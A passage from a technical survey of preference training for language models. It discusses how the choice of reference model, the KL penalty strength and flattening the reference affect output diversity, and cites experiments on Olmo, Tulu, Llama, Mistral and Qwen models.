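| Two answers, 60% and 40% | 48% | 45% |
| Two answers, 95% and 5% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
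| One answer at 50%, 500 answers at 0.1% each | 75% | 3.1% |

Lowering the temperature barely changes the even split but removes most of the variety from the lopsided one, so by this measure the even split goes from about 5 times as diverse as the lopsided one at T = 1 to about 31 times as diverse at T = 0.6. The long-tailed distribution is the most diverse of the three at T = 1 but loses nearly all its variety at T = 0.6. A low temperature can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Temperature also affects pass@k, because raising it usually makes a single attempt less reliable but can increase the chance that one of many succeeds.

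Temperature 1 is the relevant setting for judging how concentrated a reference is, because the KL penalty normally uses the reference's unmodified probabilities. This doesn't apply when a developer builds a temperature into the reference, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

### What happened when researchers varied the KL coefficient

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early comparison of output diversity between training stages. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then by reinforcement learning, with the supervised model as the reference and β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post shared more phrases and were closer in meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences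 contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

On instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference on any measure. They suspected that their metrics, designed for short texts, worked poorly on longer ones. They also warned that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen responses, which distorts most diversity metrics. They did not measure the diversity of the pretrained model, so we can't tell from their results how much variety supervised training had already removed.

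They then repeated the reinforcement learning with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values produced less varied summaries of each post, and generally worse ones. The objective can't explain this, since the policy started at the reference, the supervised model, and a very large β should have kept it as diverse as that model. The training process is a likelier cause, perhaps through noise in the sampled KL estimate, which a larger β amplifies, but the sweep did not test this.

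Other experiments showed the opposite effect. *SuperHF* (2023), which replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training, reports that LLaMA's completions became very similar without a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, their similarity stayed almost at the pretrained model's level, but rewards were slightly lower. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made Gemma-2B's output more diverse but lowered its alignment performance.

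In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty while training models to favor one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. Each question had only two options, so in reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 they could compute the reward and the KL penalty exactly, without sampling noise. A weaker penalty made the favored side more dominant by default and made the model harder to steer to the other side with an explicit instruction. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini showed the same loss of steerability. In these experiments, the labels created the concentration and the penalty limited it. Like the other sweeps, this one shows that the strength of the penalty matters, but it used the same reference throughout, so it can't show the effect of changing the reference.

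### Comparing versions of the same model

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared pretrained Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four fine-tuned versions of each. One was Meta's instruct model. The other three came from Tulu, an open training recipe, after its supervised stage, after DPO and after its final reinforcement learning stage. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the fine-tuned models strongly favored 7, and their distributions were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than those of the pretrained models. The supervised Tulu model was the closest to uniform of the four. But 7 was also the pretrained models' most common answer, so the bias probably began in pretraining and grew during fine-tuning.

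A frequency count can mislead when models are asked for ten numbers at once. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the pretrained model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, whereas random sequences and the pretrained models' sequences most often had three.

Games gave a more practical test. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and an opponent that could see its probabilities searched the most likely one, so more predictable models lost more often. The 8-billion-parameter pretrained model won 67% of rounds, the supervised model 41% and the fully trained Tulu model 22%. In small poetry contests between 70-billion-parameter models, human judges found the pretrained model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preference correlated with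 pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

Comparisons like these often change the prompt format as well as the model. West and Potts used the format suited to each model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compared branching factors across the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, using official chat templates for the aligned models. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which includes a version of that study, reports that alignment sharply concentrates probability early in a response. Some of this effect might come from the template.

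Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ruled this out for two model families by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned successor and added varying amounts of the difference to the pretrained model. They asked each resulting model to sample from stated distributions, such as a fair coin, and measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. For the supervised OLMo-2 model, this error was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, so the models were becoming more concentrated.

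The same test gave average errors of about 0.2 for the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. Mistral's published pipeline uses supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, so the increase does not require a preference stage. Further training alone is not enough to cause it either, since a Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than the original pretrained model's 0.203.

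In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models using the checkpoints published after each training stage, comparing 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks. In the Think line, supervised training on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's semantic diversity. The Instruct line was only 38% below the pretrained model after supervised training on a wider range of sources. DPO then removed a further 4 percentage points in Think and 23 in Instruct. The final Think model retained 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and the final Instruct model retained 34%.

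Broader supervised data might explain why Instruct lost less diversity, but the two models were not trained independently. Instruct's supervised training started from the supervised Think model, so it partly restored diversity that Think had already lost. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6, while the pretrained model's recommended setting is 1, so the percentages might differ at the temperature that matters for a reference.

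Diversity fell in meaning rather than wording. On a story-writing task, the Think line's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore semantic diversity on most tasks, so the reasoning format was not the cause.

The effect of supervised training on diversity depends heavily on the data. *SED-SFT* (2026) attributes the drop in diversity to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, because it pushes the model towards the one response given for each prompt. But if the data contain many different answers to the same prompt, cross-entropy pushes the model towards the distribution of those answers.

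### Losing errors and losing answers

Some loss of diversity is desirable because it comes from removing mistakes. In the three-answer example, preference training at β = 0.5 reduces the effective number of answers from 1.80 to 1.66, but among correct answers alone the number stays at 1.63.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by repeating their measurements on correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, less than 10% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing errors.

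Even the pretrained model had little variety among its correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About half of its 16 answers were correct, and the correct ones had only 1.7 effective meanings. The fine-tuned models had between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the verifiable tasks. On problems like these, using the pretrained model as the reference would add few new kinds of final answer, though it might add different ways of reaching them.

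The GSM8K results also show that pass@k can hide a large difference between models. The pretrained model answered 56% of the problems correctly in one attempt and the final Think model answered 93%, but with 16 attempts all the models reached 94–97%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model gave nearly the same answer to each problem every time.

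### Models that are too dispersed

A model meant to match a population can be too diverse as well as too concentrated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared the collision probability of four small instruction-tuned models with that of human responses. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat each other. On three opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity between programs, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too dispersed and both Gemma models too concentrated. Qwen3.5-4B was therefore too concentrated on surveys but too dispersed on code.

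Some of the extra variety in the models' code may be mistakes, because their programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs were all accepted solutions. A reward for correctness would remove that variety. The study also started from instruction-tuned models, so its results don't show whether pretrained models are too dispersed.

More supervised data moved the models towards the human level of repetition, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller datasets could move the ratio further from 1, and Qwen3.5-2B's rose to 2.22 on one survey before coming back down. A ratio of 1 means only that the model repeats itself as often as people do, and its answers could still differ from theirs.

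The paper proves that the gap between the model's and the population's collision probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the population's distribution and q the model's. Supervised training reduces this divergence. The bound gives much more assurance about multiple-choice answers than about essays. For a short survey answer with a divergence of 0.04, the gap can't exceed 0.2. For a 200-token response with a divergence of 0.01 per token, the total divergence is 2 and the bound is 1.41, which is no constraint because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

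### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave the right proportions.

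That is weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the proportions. Opinion surveys are a better test, since the model has to supply the distribution itself. On 100 survey questions, GPT-4o's average error was 0.22 when it was asked to estimate the distribution of answers and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people. When combinations of person and question were run 50 times each, 57% produced the same answer every time.

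Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On some of the artificial tasks, the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers differed by 14. A 70–30 split between them would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

The KL penalty uses the probabilities of individual responses, so alternatives that a model can describe but almost never produces add no useful spread to a reference. Models can also lose this knowledge during training. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, on most questions where the models could no longer follow the opposing view, they had also lost the ability to identify the response that expressed it.

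### How much is already present in the supervised model

A supervised reference can pass on only the concentration it already has. The table shows how much of the total change from the pretrained model to the final model had occurred by the end of supervised training. Each Tulu score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model and measure | Pretrained | Supervised | Final | Share of the change present after supervised training |
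|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, semantic diversity | 100% | 38% | 38% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, semantic diversity | 100% | 62% | 34% | 58% |
| OLMo-2, sampling error | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.442 | 41% |
| Tulu 8B, hide-and-seek | 33.8 | −18.2 | −55.2 | 58% |
| Tulu 70B, hide-and-seek | 51.0 | 6.2 | −33.6 | 53% |
| Tulu 8B, rock paper scissors | −21.6 | −25.4 | −40.1 | 21% |
| Tulu 70B, rock paper scissors | −15.0 | −21.3 | −33.6 | 34% |

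The share of the change already present after supervised training ranges from about a fifth to all of it, even between two games played by the same models. The rest appeared later and must have come from something other than the supervised model's own concentration, such as typicality bias in the preference data or the training process. In OLMo-2, DPO added slightly more sampling error than supervised training did.

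These shares are only upper limits on how much the supervised reference contributes. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, so it would begin just as concentrated if the penalty used a different reference or none. A model that starts out concentrated can also stay that way without a reference. In the Olmo 3 Think line, semantic diversity rose by only 4 percentage points during reinforcement learning, even though that stage had no KL penalty.

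A model can become concentrated during training even with a KL penalty, so concentration after training doesn't show that the reference caused it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* trained Qwen and Phi models with several algorithms, including versions of GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy eventually collapsed with all the baseline methods as the models lost distinct solution strategies they had at the start.

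Comparisons of released checkpoints can show when diversity falls, but each stage changes the data, the training method and often the prompt format together. Jang and colleagues' weight experiment isolates the effect of the whole fine-tuning update, and the exact sweep by Dierking and colleagues isolates the strength of the penalty. Isolating the choice of reference would require several training runs with the same starting policy, data, reward and β but different references, which neither study provides.

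## Which model or checkpoint should serve as the reference?

Most preference training runs start the policy from the same model that serves as the reference, often by default. The DPO configurations in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) don't specify a reference, so the training software uses a frozen copy of the starting policy. That copy is Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training in some runs, and the raw pretrained model in runs that skip that step. A developer could instead set the reference to an earlier checkpoint or a different model.

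### Starting the policy away from the reference

If the starting policy π₀ equals the reference π_ref, the KL penalty is zero at the first step. Otherwise the run begins with a penalty of β KL(π₀ ‖ π_ref), and training can improve the objective just by undoing the difference. Suppose a supervised model's log-probabilities exceed the pretrained model's by an average of 0.1 per token over its own 200-token responses. The total log ratio then averages 20 per response, which gives a penalty of 1 unit of reward at β = 0.05. The policy can reduce this penalty by returning to pretrained habits, such as continuing a request with more requests. With a pretrained reference, the policy therefore has reason to keep the useful behavior that supervised training added only if the reward for it outweighs the penalty.

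A small β avoids most of this drawback, but it also makes the reference matter less in practice. Suppose the policy starts at probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, with the wrong answer last, while the reference is the more even 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The optimal policy makes the two correct answers equally likely. At β = 0.001, a policy that drops the wrong answer but keeps the correct ones at their starting ratio of 2.8 to 1 scores only about 0.0001 below that optimum. Sampling noise would easily hide the difference, so the model could keep favoring the first answer despite the more even reference.

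In DPO, the reference changes how much each preference pair counts. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, with Δ_θ for the policy and Δ_ref for the reference. Each pair's gradient has the weight

λ = σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)).

At β = 0.05, a pair's starting weight is 0.73 if the reference's margin is 20 higher than the policy's and 0.27 if it is 20 lower, compared with the usual 0.5. Using a separate reference therefore gives more weight early in training to pairs whose margin is higher under the reference than under the policy.

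### Pretrained, supervised and distilled references

A pretrained model usually covers a wider range of responses than the supervised model fine-tuned from it, but it also gives more probability to errors and to text that ignores the request. The supervised model uses the right format and makes many of those failures unlikely. However, it can also give little probability to good answers that were missing from its training examples, and the KL penalty then makes it harder for preference fine-tuning to raise their probability.

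Developers often narrow the reference further by distilling a large model into a smaller one before preference training, because the smaller model takes less compute to train. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, tested the opposite order. In a synthetic task, the true distribution had eight clusters, and the reward was designed to favor one of them. They began preference training either from a broad model with six clusters or from a distilled one with three or four. Both routes ended with a model of the same small size. Over 20 random seeds, training the broad model first and distilling it afterwards gave higher rewards with less variation. Preference training first also did better in experiments with SmolLM2 language models of 360 and 135 million parameters.

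Changing the order of the stages changes the starting policy, its size and the reference together, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reference. Cha and Cho's explanation, that the penalty becomes infinitely large as a good response's probability under the reference approaches zero, doesn't hold at the start of training. A policy that starts at the reference gives the response the same tiny probability, so the log ratio is zero. The obstacle at that point is that the policy almost never samples the response. The penalty becomes important later. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two gives it a log ratio of 13.1, which is a penalty of 0.66 units of reward at β = 0.05.

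### Changing only the reference in DPO

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) came close to isolating the effect of the reference by keeping the starting policy and the data fixed. Liu and colleagues started with two supervised models of 7 billion parameters, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, built on Llama 2. They trained the models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of model responses scored by GPT-4, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The scores below are win rates in percent, adjusted for response length.

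When each supervised model served as its own reference, β = 0.1, the value used in earlier work, was too high. The Mistral model scored 14.03 at β = 0.1, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. Tulu peaked at 10.46 with β = 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. As the penalty weakened, the Mistral policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in more of the validation pairs (49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005), even though its answers got worse between 0.01 and 0.005. The weaker penalties also sharply lowered the probability of the token that ends a response, which made responses longer.

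Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference and tried five values of β for each new one.

| Reference | Mistral 7B: best score | Tulu 2 7B: best score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| Own supervised model | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |
| Own DPO-trained model | 16.75 (β = 1) | not tested |

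When a stronger reference helped, it worked best with a much larger β. By the ratio identity, a large β shrinks the reward term, so the policy mostly copies the reference's margins. This is a form of distillation when the reference is a better model, whereas the policy would learn nothing from copying its own supervised model. The Mistral policy's best score was 20.25, close to the 20.55 that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 achieved by itself.

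A stronger reference did not always give better results. Llama 3 70B scored 34.40 on its own, yet the Mistral policy did worse with it than with its own supervised model. With the Mistral reference, Tulu never beat its starting score, and its output was degenerate at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be similar to the policy, perhaps through a shared base model or similar pretraining data. The evidence is thin because it comes from four pairings on one benchmark of about 800 prompts, and Tulu gained only 0.71 points from Llama 3.

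The two models in that last pairing use different tokenizers. DPO can still combine them because it needs only the total log-probability of each response. A penalty that compares next-token distributions would need a shared vocabulary or a way to map between the two vocabularies.

### Later tests of stronger references

The finding about penalty strength also held in a wider search. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried β values from 0.005 to 1 on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. The best value for ordinary DPO was between 0.005 and 0.05 in all four settings.

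*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides further support for strong references from the same model family. Its experiments used a modified version of DPO with references already trained with SimPO, which needs no reference model. Replacing them with the supervised reference lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.7 to 29.3 for Llama 3 8B Base and from 49.5 to 45.3 for the Instruct version.

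Yuan and colleagues also found that even the SimPO-trained reference gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, although the pretrained and supervised models did so more often. On such pairs, the reference's margin (the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's) is negative, which can reduce the pair's training weight too early. In their example, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's is −1, with β = 1. The policy still favors the rejected response by a factor of 2.7, but the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Their modified loss treats negative reference margins as zero. With the same supervised reference and settings, it raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%.

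Yuan and colleagues calculated the 45% figure from total log-probabilities, without correcting for length. A reference can therefore have a negative margin simply because the preferred response is longer. In UltraFeedback, according to Pan and colleagues, the lengths of the two responses differ on average by 46.5% of the longer one. The 45% figure therefore doesn't mean that the reference misjudged the quality of nearly half the pairs.

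### Using an optimized model as a guide

Pre-DPO runs preference training twice. The first round trains the supervised model with DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the original supervised model and runs DPO on the same data, using the first round's result as a frozen reference, which Pan and colleagues call a guiding reference. This reference gives more weight to pairs whose margins improved in the first round and less to pairs the model failed to learn in that round.

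Across eight comparisons, the second round raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score by an average of 2.5 points. Extra training time does not explain the gain, at least for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. One epoch of DPO scored 36.3 and two epochs scored 35.2, while Pre-DPO, with the same compute as two epochs, scored 39.3. The guide worked best on data it had already seen, but the benefit varied. When Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in half, a guide trained on the same half as the policy raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9 for one half, but only from 13.9 to 14.1 for the other. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried almost the same procedure, and their policy beat its DPO-trained reference by only 0.5 points.

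In exact theory, an optimized reference provides no new target. If the first round reaches π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β₁), then training from π₁ with strength β₂ has the optimum

π₂ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂).

The original reference would give the same result with a penalty strength of β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂). In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 0.5 match one round at β = 0.25. Either way, the wrong answer's probability falls to about 0.001 and the ratio between the correct answers stays at 2.8 to 1. When DPO produces the guide, the gains must therefore come from imperfect training, for example from better weighting of limited data.

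In practice, training can also make the guide more concentrated than its exact optimum. If the first round widens the ratio between the correct answers from 2.8 to 6, the second round's optimum also has a ratio of 6, so the second round's target includes an accident of the first round's training. Pan and colleagues evaluated win rates and response lengths, which would not reveal this change in the ratio.

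### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

An earlier checkpoint can retain skills that later training damaged, but it lacks what the model has learned since. Recent work mostly uses such checkpoints for repair, through on-policy distillation. The damaged model generates responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the checkpoint's. This amounts to training on the KL penalty without a reward, so the optimum is the checkpoint.

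*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) gives an example. After training with verifiable rewards, a model had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap) of 50.4 on extracting answers from text in Indian languages. Another 20 steps with a reward based on an AI judge cut the score to 17.7. Distilling from the earlier checkpoint for 20 steps then raised it to 47.1, recovering about 90% of the loss.

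*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar repair that recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks. The repair spread well beyond the tasks in its training prompts, which contained mathematics and multiple-choice questions but no extraction, translation or code. This spread also changed behavior that did not need fixing. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) tries to limit such changes by using the original open model as the teacher on general prompts and the specialized model on prompts from its own field.

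*Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea within a single reinforcement learning run, which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and saved 100 checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 validation questions, while 4,553 were each solved by at least three checkpoints. This gap probably overstates how much the model forgot. If the checkpoints behaved like independent attempts, a question that each had only a 5% chance of solving would still have an 88% chance of being solved by at least three of them.

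The distillation results are better evidence of recoverable skill. Bian and colleagues started from the best checkpoint and repeatedly chose the teacher that solved the most questions the student was missing, giving extra weight to neglected questions. They trained only on the student's failed attempts at questions where the teacher succeeded more often. This protects newer skills better than pulling the whole policy back. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose by 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 7.4 and 2.6 points for two others.

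Bian and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence, *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) uses the forward one, and the Indic model report mixes the two equally. With no reward in the objective, both directions have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher. The experiments show that an old checkpoint can restore lost behavior, but they don't test whether using it as the reference from the start would have preserved that behavior.

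### Shaping the reference through supervised training

A developer can also keep the usual supervised reference but train it differently. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that narrowing from standard cross-entropy is a particular risk on small datasets.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss called GEM. Compared with cross-entropy, it takes more probability from the leading alternatives to the example's token and less from unlikely ones. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third. Cross-entropy lowers the fourth token's logit in proportion to 0.1. GEM, with the setting used in the paper's experiments, lowers it in proportion to 0.064 and lowers the first token's logit more than cross-entropy does. At its exact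 solution, GEM reproduces the data distribution raised to the power 0.7 and renormalized. If three answers made up 70%, 25% and 5% of the training examples, the model would give them probabilities of about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.10. The second answer becomes more likely, but the third answer's probability roughly doubles, which is harmful if that answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback responses, once with cross-entropy and once with GEM. Entropy was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. On HumanEval, GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5%, while accuracy in a single attempt hardly changed (32.7% and 32.6%). GEM also reduced forgetting: scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for cross-entropy. They did not continue to preference training, but the ratio identity implies that the optimum would keep a broader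 supervised reference's spread among equally rewarded answers.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model from before supervised training to decide which tokens to learn from. PriFT-prob multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability under that frozen model. PriFT-mass keeps a token only if the tokens no more likely than it make up at least half of the frozen model's total probability. An earlier method, DFT, computes its token weights from the model being trained, which creates a feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe in reinforcement learning.

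The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 100,000 mathematics examples, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Supervised training | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95% | 64.12% |
| Standard cross-entropy | 23.54% | 55.52% |
| DFT | 35.89% | 53.86% |
| DFT with a KL penalty towards the original model | 35.90% | 60.85% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.65% | 68.62% |
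| PriFT-mass | 40.67% | 69.60% |

DFT made single attempts much more accurate but left many tokens with almost no entropy, and it solved fewer problems within 16 attempts (pass@16) than the original model. Adding a penalty for diverging from the original model recovered 7 points of pass@16 without lowering single-attempt accuracy. Both versions of PriFT kept entropy higher than DFT did and beat it on both single-attempt accuracy and pass@16. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-mass reached a pass@16 of 65.58%, well above standard training's 55.03% but slightly below the original model's 66.40%.

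Results also depended on which model supplied the weights. In medical question answering, performance fell substantially when the frozen model had already been trained with DFT on just 2,000 examples. Using a stronger model gave mixed results, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with weights from a mathematics model of the same size, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better with its own weights than with those from the 7-billion-parameter version.

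Wang and colleagues then ran the same reinforcement learning on several of the supervised models. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the DFT model finished with a pass@16 of 59.40%, compared with 70.24% for the model from standard supervised training and 70.16% for the PriFT-prob model. The PriFT-prob model had better single-attempt accuracy than the standard one, at 46.23% against 42.67%. They used DAPO, a GRPO variant that normally has no KL penalty, so the supervised model probably affected these results as the starting policy, not as the reference.

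## What does flattening the reference change?

GEM flattens a model's distribution during supervised training. A developer can get a similar effect without retraining the reference, by raising its probabilities to a power γ between 0 and 1 and renormalizing:

π_γ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^γ / Z_γ(x), where Z_γ(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x)^γ.

At γ = 1 this is the original reference, and as γ approaches 0 it approaches a uniform distribution. In between, every log ratio shrinks by the factor γ, so a response that was 100 times as likely as another is only 10 times as likely at γ = 0.5. The order of the responses never changes. The optimal policy is now proportional to π_ref^γ exp(r/β), and the ratio identity becomes

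log[π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)] = γ log[π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β.

When two answers have equal rewards, only the first term remains. Lowering γ therefore narrows the gap between tied answers, which lowering β can't do.

In the three-answer example, γ = 0.5 changes the reference probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.536, 0.320 and 0.143. At β = 0.5, the optimum is then 0.612, 0.366 and 0.022. The ratio between the probabilities of the two correct answers falls from 2.8 to about 1.67, but the wrong answer becomes about three times as likely as under the ordinary optimum.

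The equivalence between references and rewards explains the side effect. Flattening amounts to keeping the old reference and adding a bonus of −β(1 − γ) log π_ref(y | x) to the reward, which is larger for less likely responses. Here the correct answers get bonuses of 0.09 and 0.35, while the wrong answer gets 0.75 because it is the least likely.

If the reward is reliable, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.317 can undo this damage. It brings the wrong answer back to 0.7% and leaves the correct answers at 1.67 to 1. So with a verifier, a flatter reference and a somewhat weaker penalty split the correct answers more evenly without adding errors. This combination is less attractive with a learned reward model, because a weaker penalty magnifies the model's errors.

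### When poor responses outnumber good ones

Flattening is riskier than an example with three answers suggests, because it can shift most of the probability to a large number of poor responses. Suppose one good response has probability 0.5 and a million poor ones share the other half equally. At γ = 0.5, each poor response goes from a millionth as likely as the good one to a thousandth as likely, so the good response's share of the reference falls to about 0.1%. To bring it back to half, its reward has to exceed theirs by β log 1000, or about 6.9β. Even at γ = 0.9, its share of the reference falls to 20%.

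Long responses make this worse, because each token is another chance to go wrong. Suppose that at every position a model gives 99% of its probability to one sensible token and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 mistaken ones. About 37% of its 100-token responses contain no mistake. Flattening with γ = 0.9 reduces that share to 2%. For 200-token responses, it falls from 13% to 0.04%.

At β = 0.001, a margin of 6.9β is only 0.0069, which any verifier easily provides. A learned reward model may not provide it, since its scores are least reliable on strange text. The reward also can't discourage such text until the policy produces it during training.

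Flattening is in one sense the natural way to add variety. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) presents a known result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in KL divergence. But entropy measures only how spread out the probability is, so it can rise just as much when the extra probability goes to nonsense.

### Soft Preference Learning

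*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* arrives at a flattened reference by splitting the KL penalty into its two terms. Its method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximizes

E[r(x, y)] + a H(π) − b H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y | x) log π_ref(y | x) is the cross-entropy. With a = b = β this is the ordinary objective. Taking a outside the last two terms shows that, apart from a constant, they equal −a KL(π ‖ π_ref^(b/a)/Z). SPL is therefore exactly a penalty of strength a towards a reference with exponent b/a, and its optimum is proportional to π_ref^(b/a) exp(r/a).

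Lowering b or raising a reduces that exponent, which flattens the reference. Lowering b leaves the reward's influence unchanged, but raising a weakens it, because the reward enters as r/a. Raising a gives the ordinary optimum at strength b with every probability raised to the power b/a. The paper calls a/b the global temperature.

| Target in the three-answer example | a | b | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
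| Ordinary optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.732, 0.261, 0.007 |
| Flattened reference only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.612, 0.366, 0.022 |
| Flattened reference, weaker penalty | 0.317 | 0.158 | 0.622, 0.371, 0.007 |
| Higher entropy weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.590, 0.352, 0.058 |

The last three rows have the same ratio between the correct answers, but with the higher entropy weight, the wrong answer has a probability of 5.8%, more than its 5% under the reference before preference training. If the aim is only to even out tied answers, lowering b is the better choice. Raising a makes sense when the reward is too sharp, for example when it exaggerates small differences in taste.

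The DPO version replaces the usual loss with

−log σ( a log[π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)] − b log[π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The sum Z cancels, so the change costs one extra coefficient and no extra computation.

### Matching the split in people's preferences

The argument for raising a is based on disagreement among raters. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference makes the two equally likely. The ordinary optimum raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that gives about a million to one, so the policy produces the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The paper extends the argument to trivial choices such as synonyms and predicts that the optimum will pick one word nearly always. This holds at β = 0.01 but is too strong at β = 0.1, where a 55–45 preference becomes 88–12.

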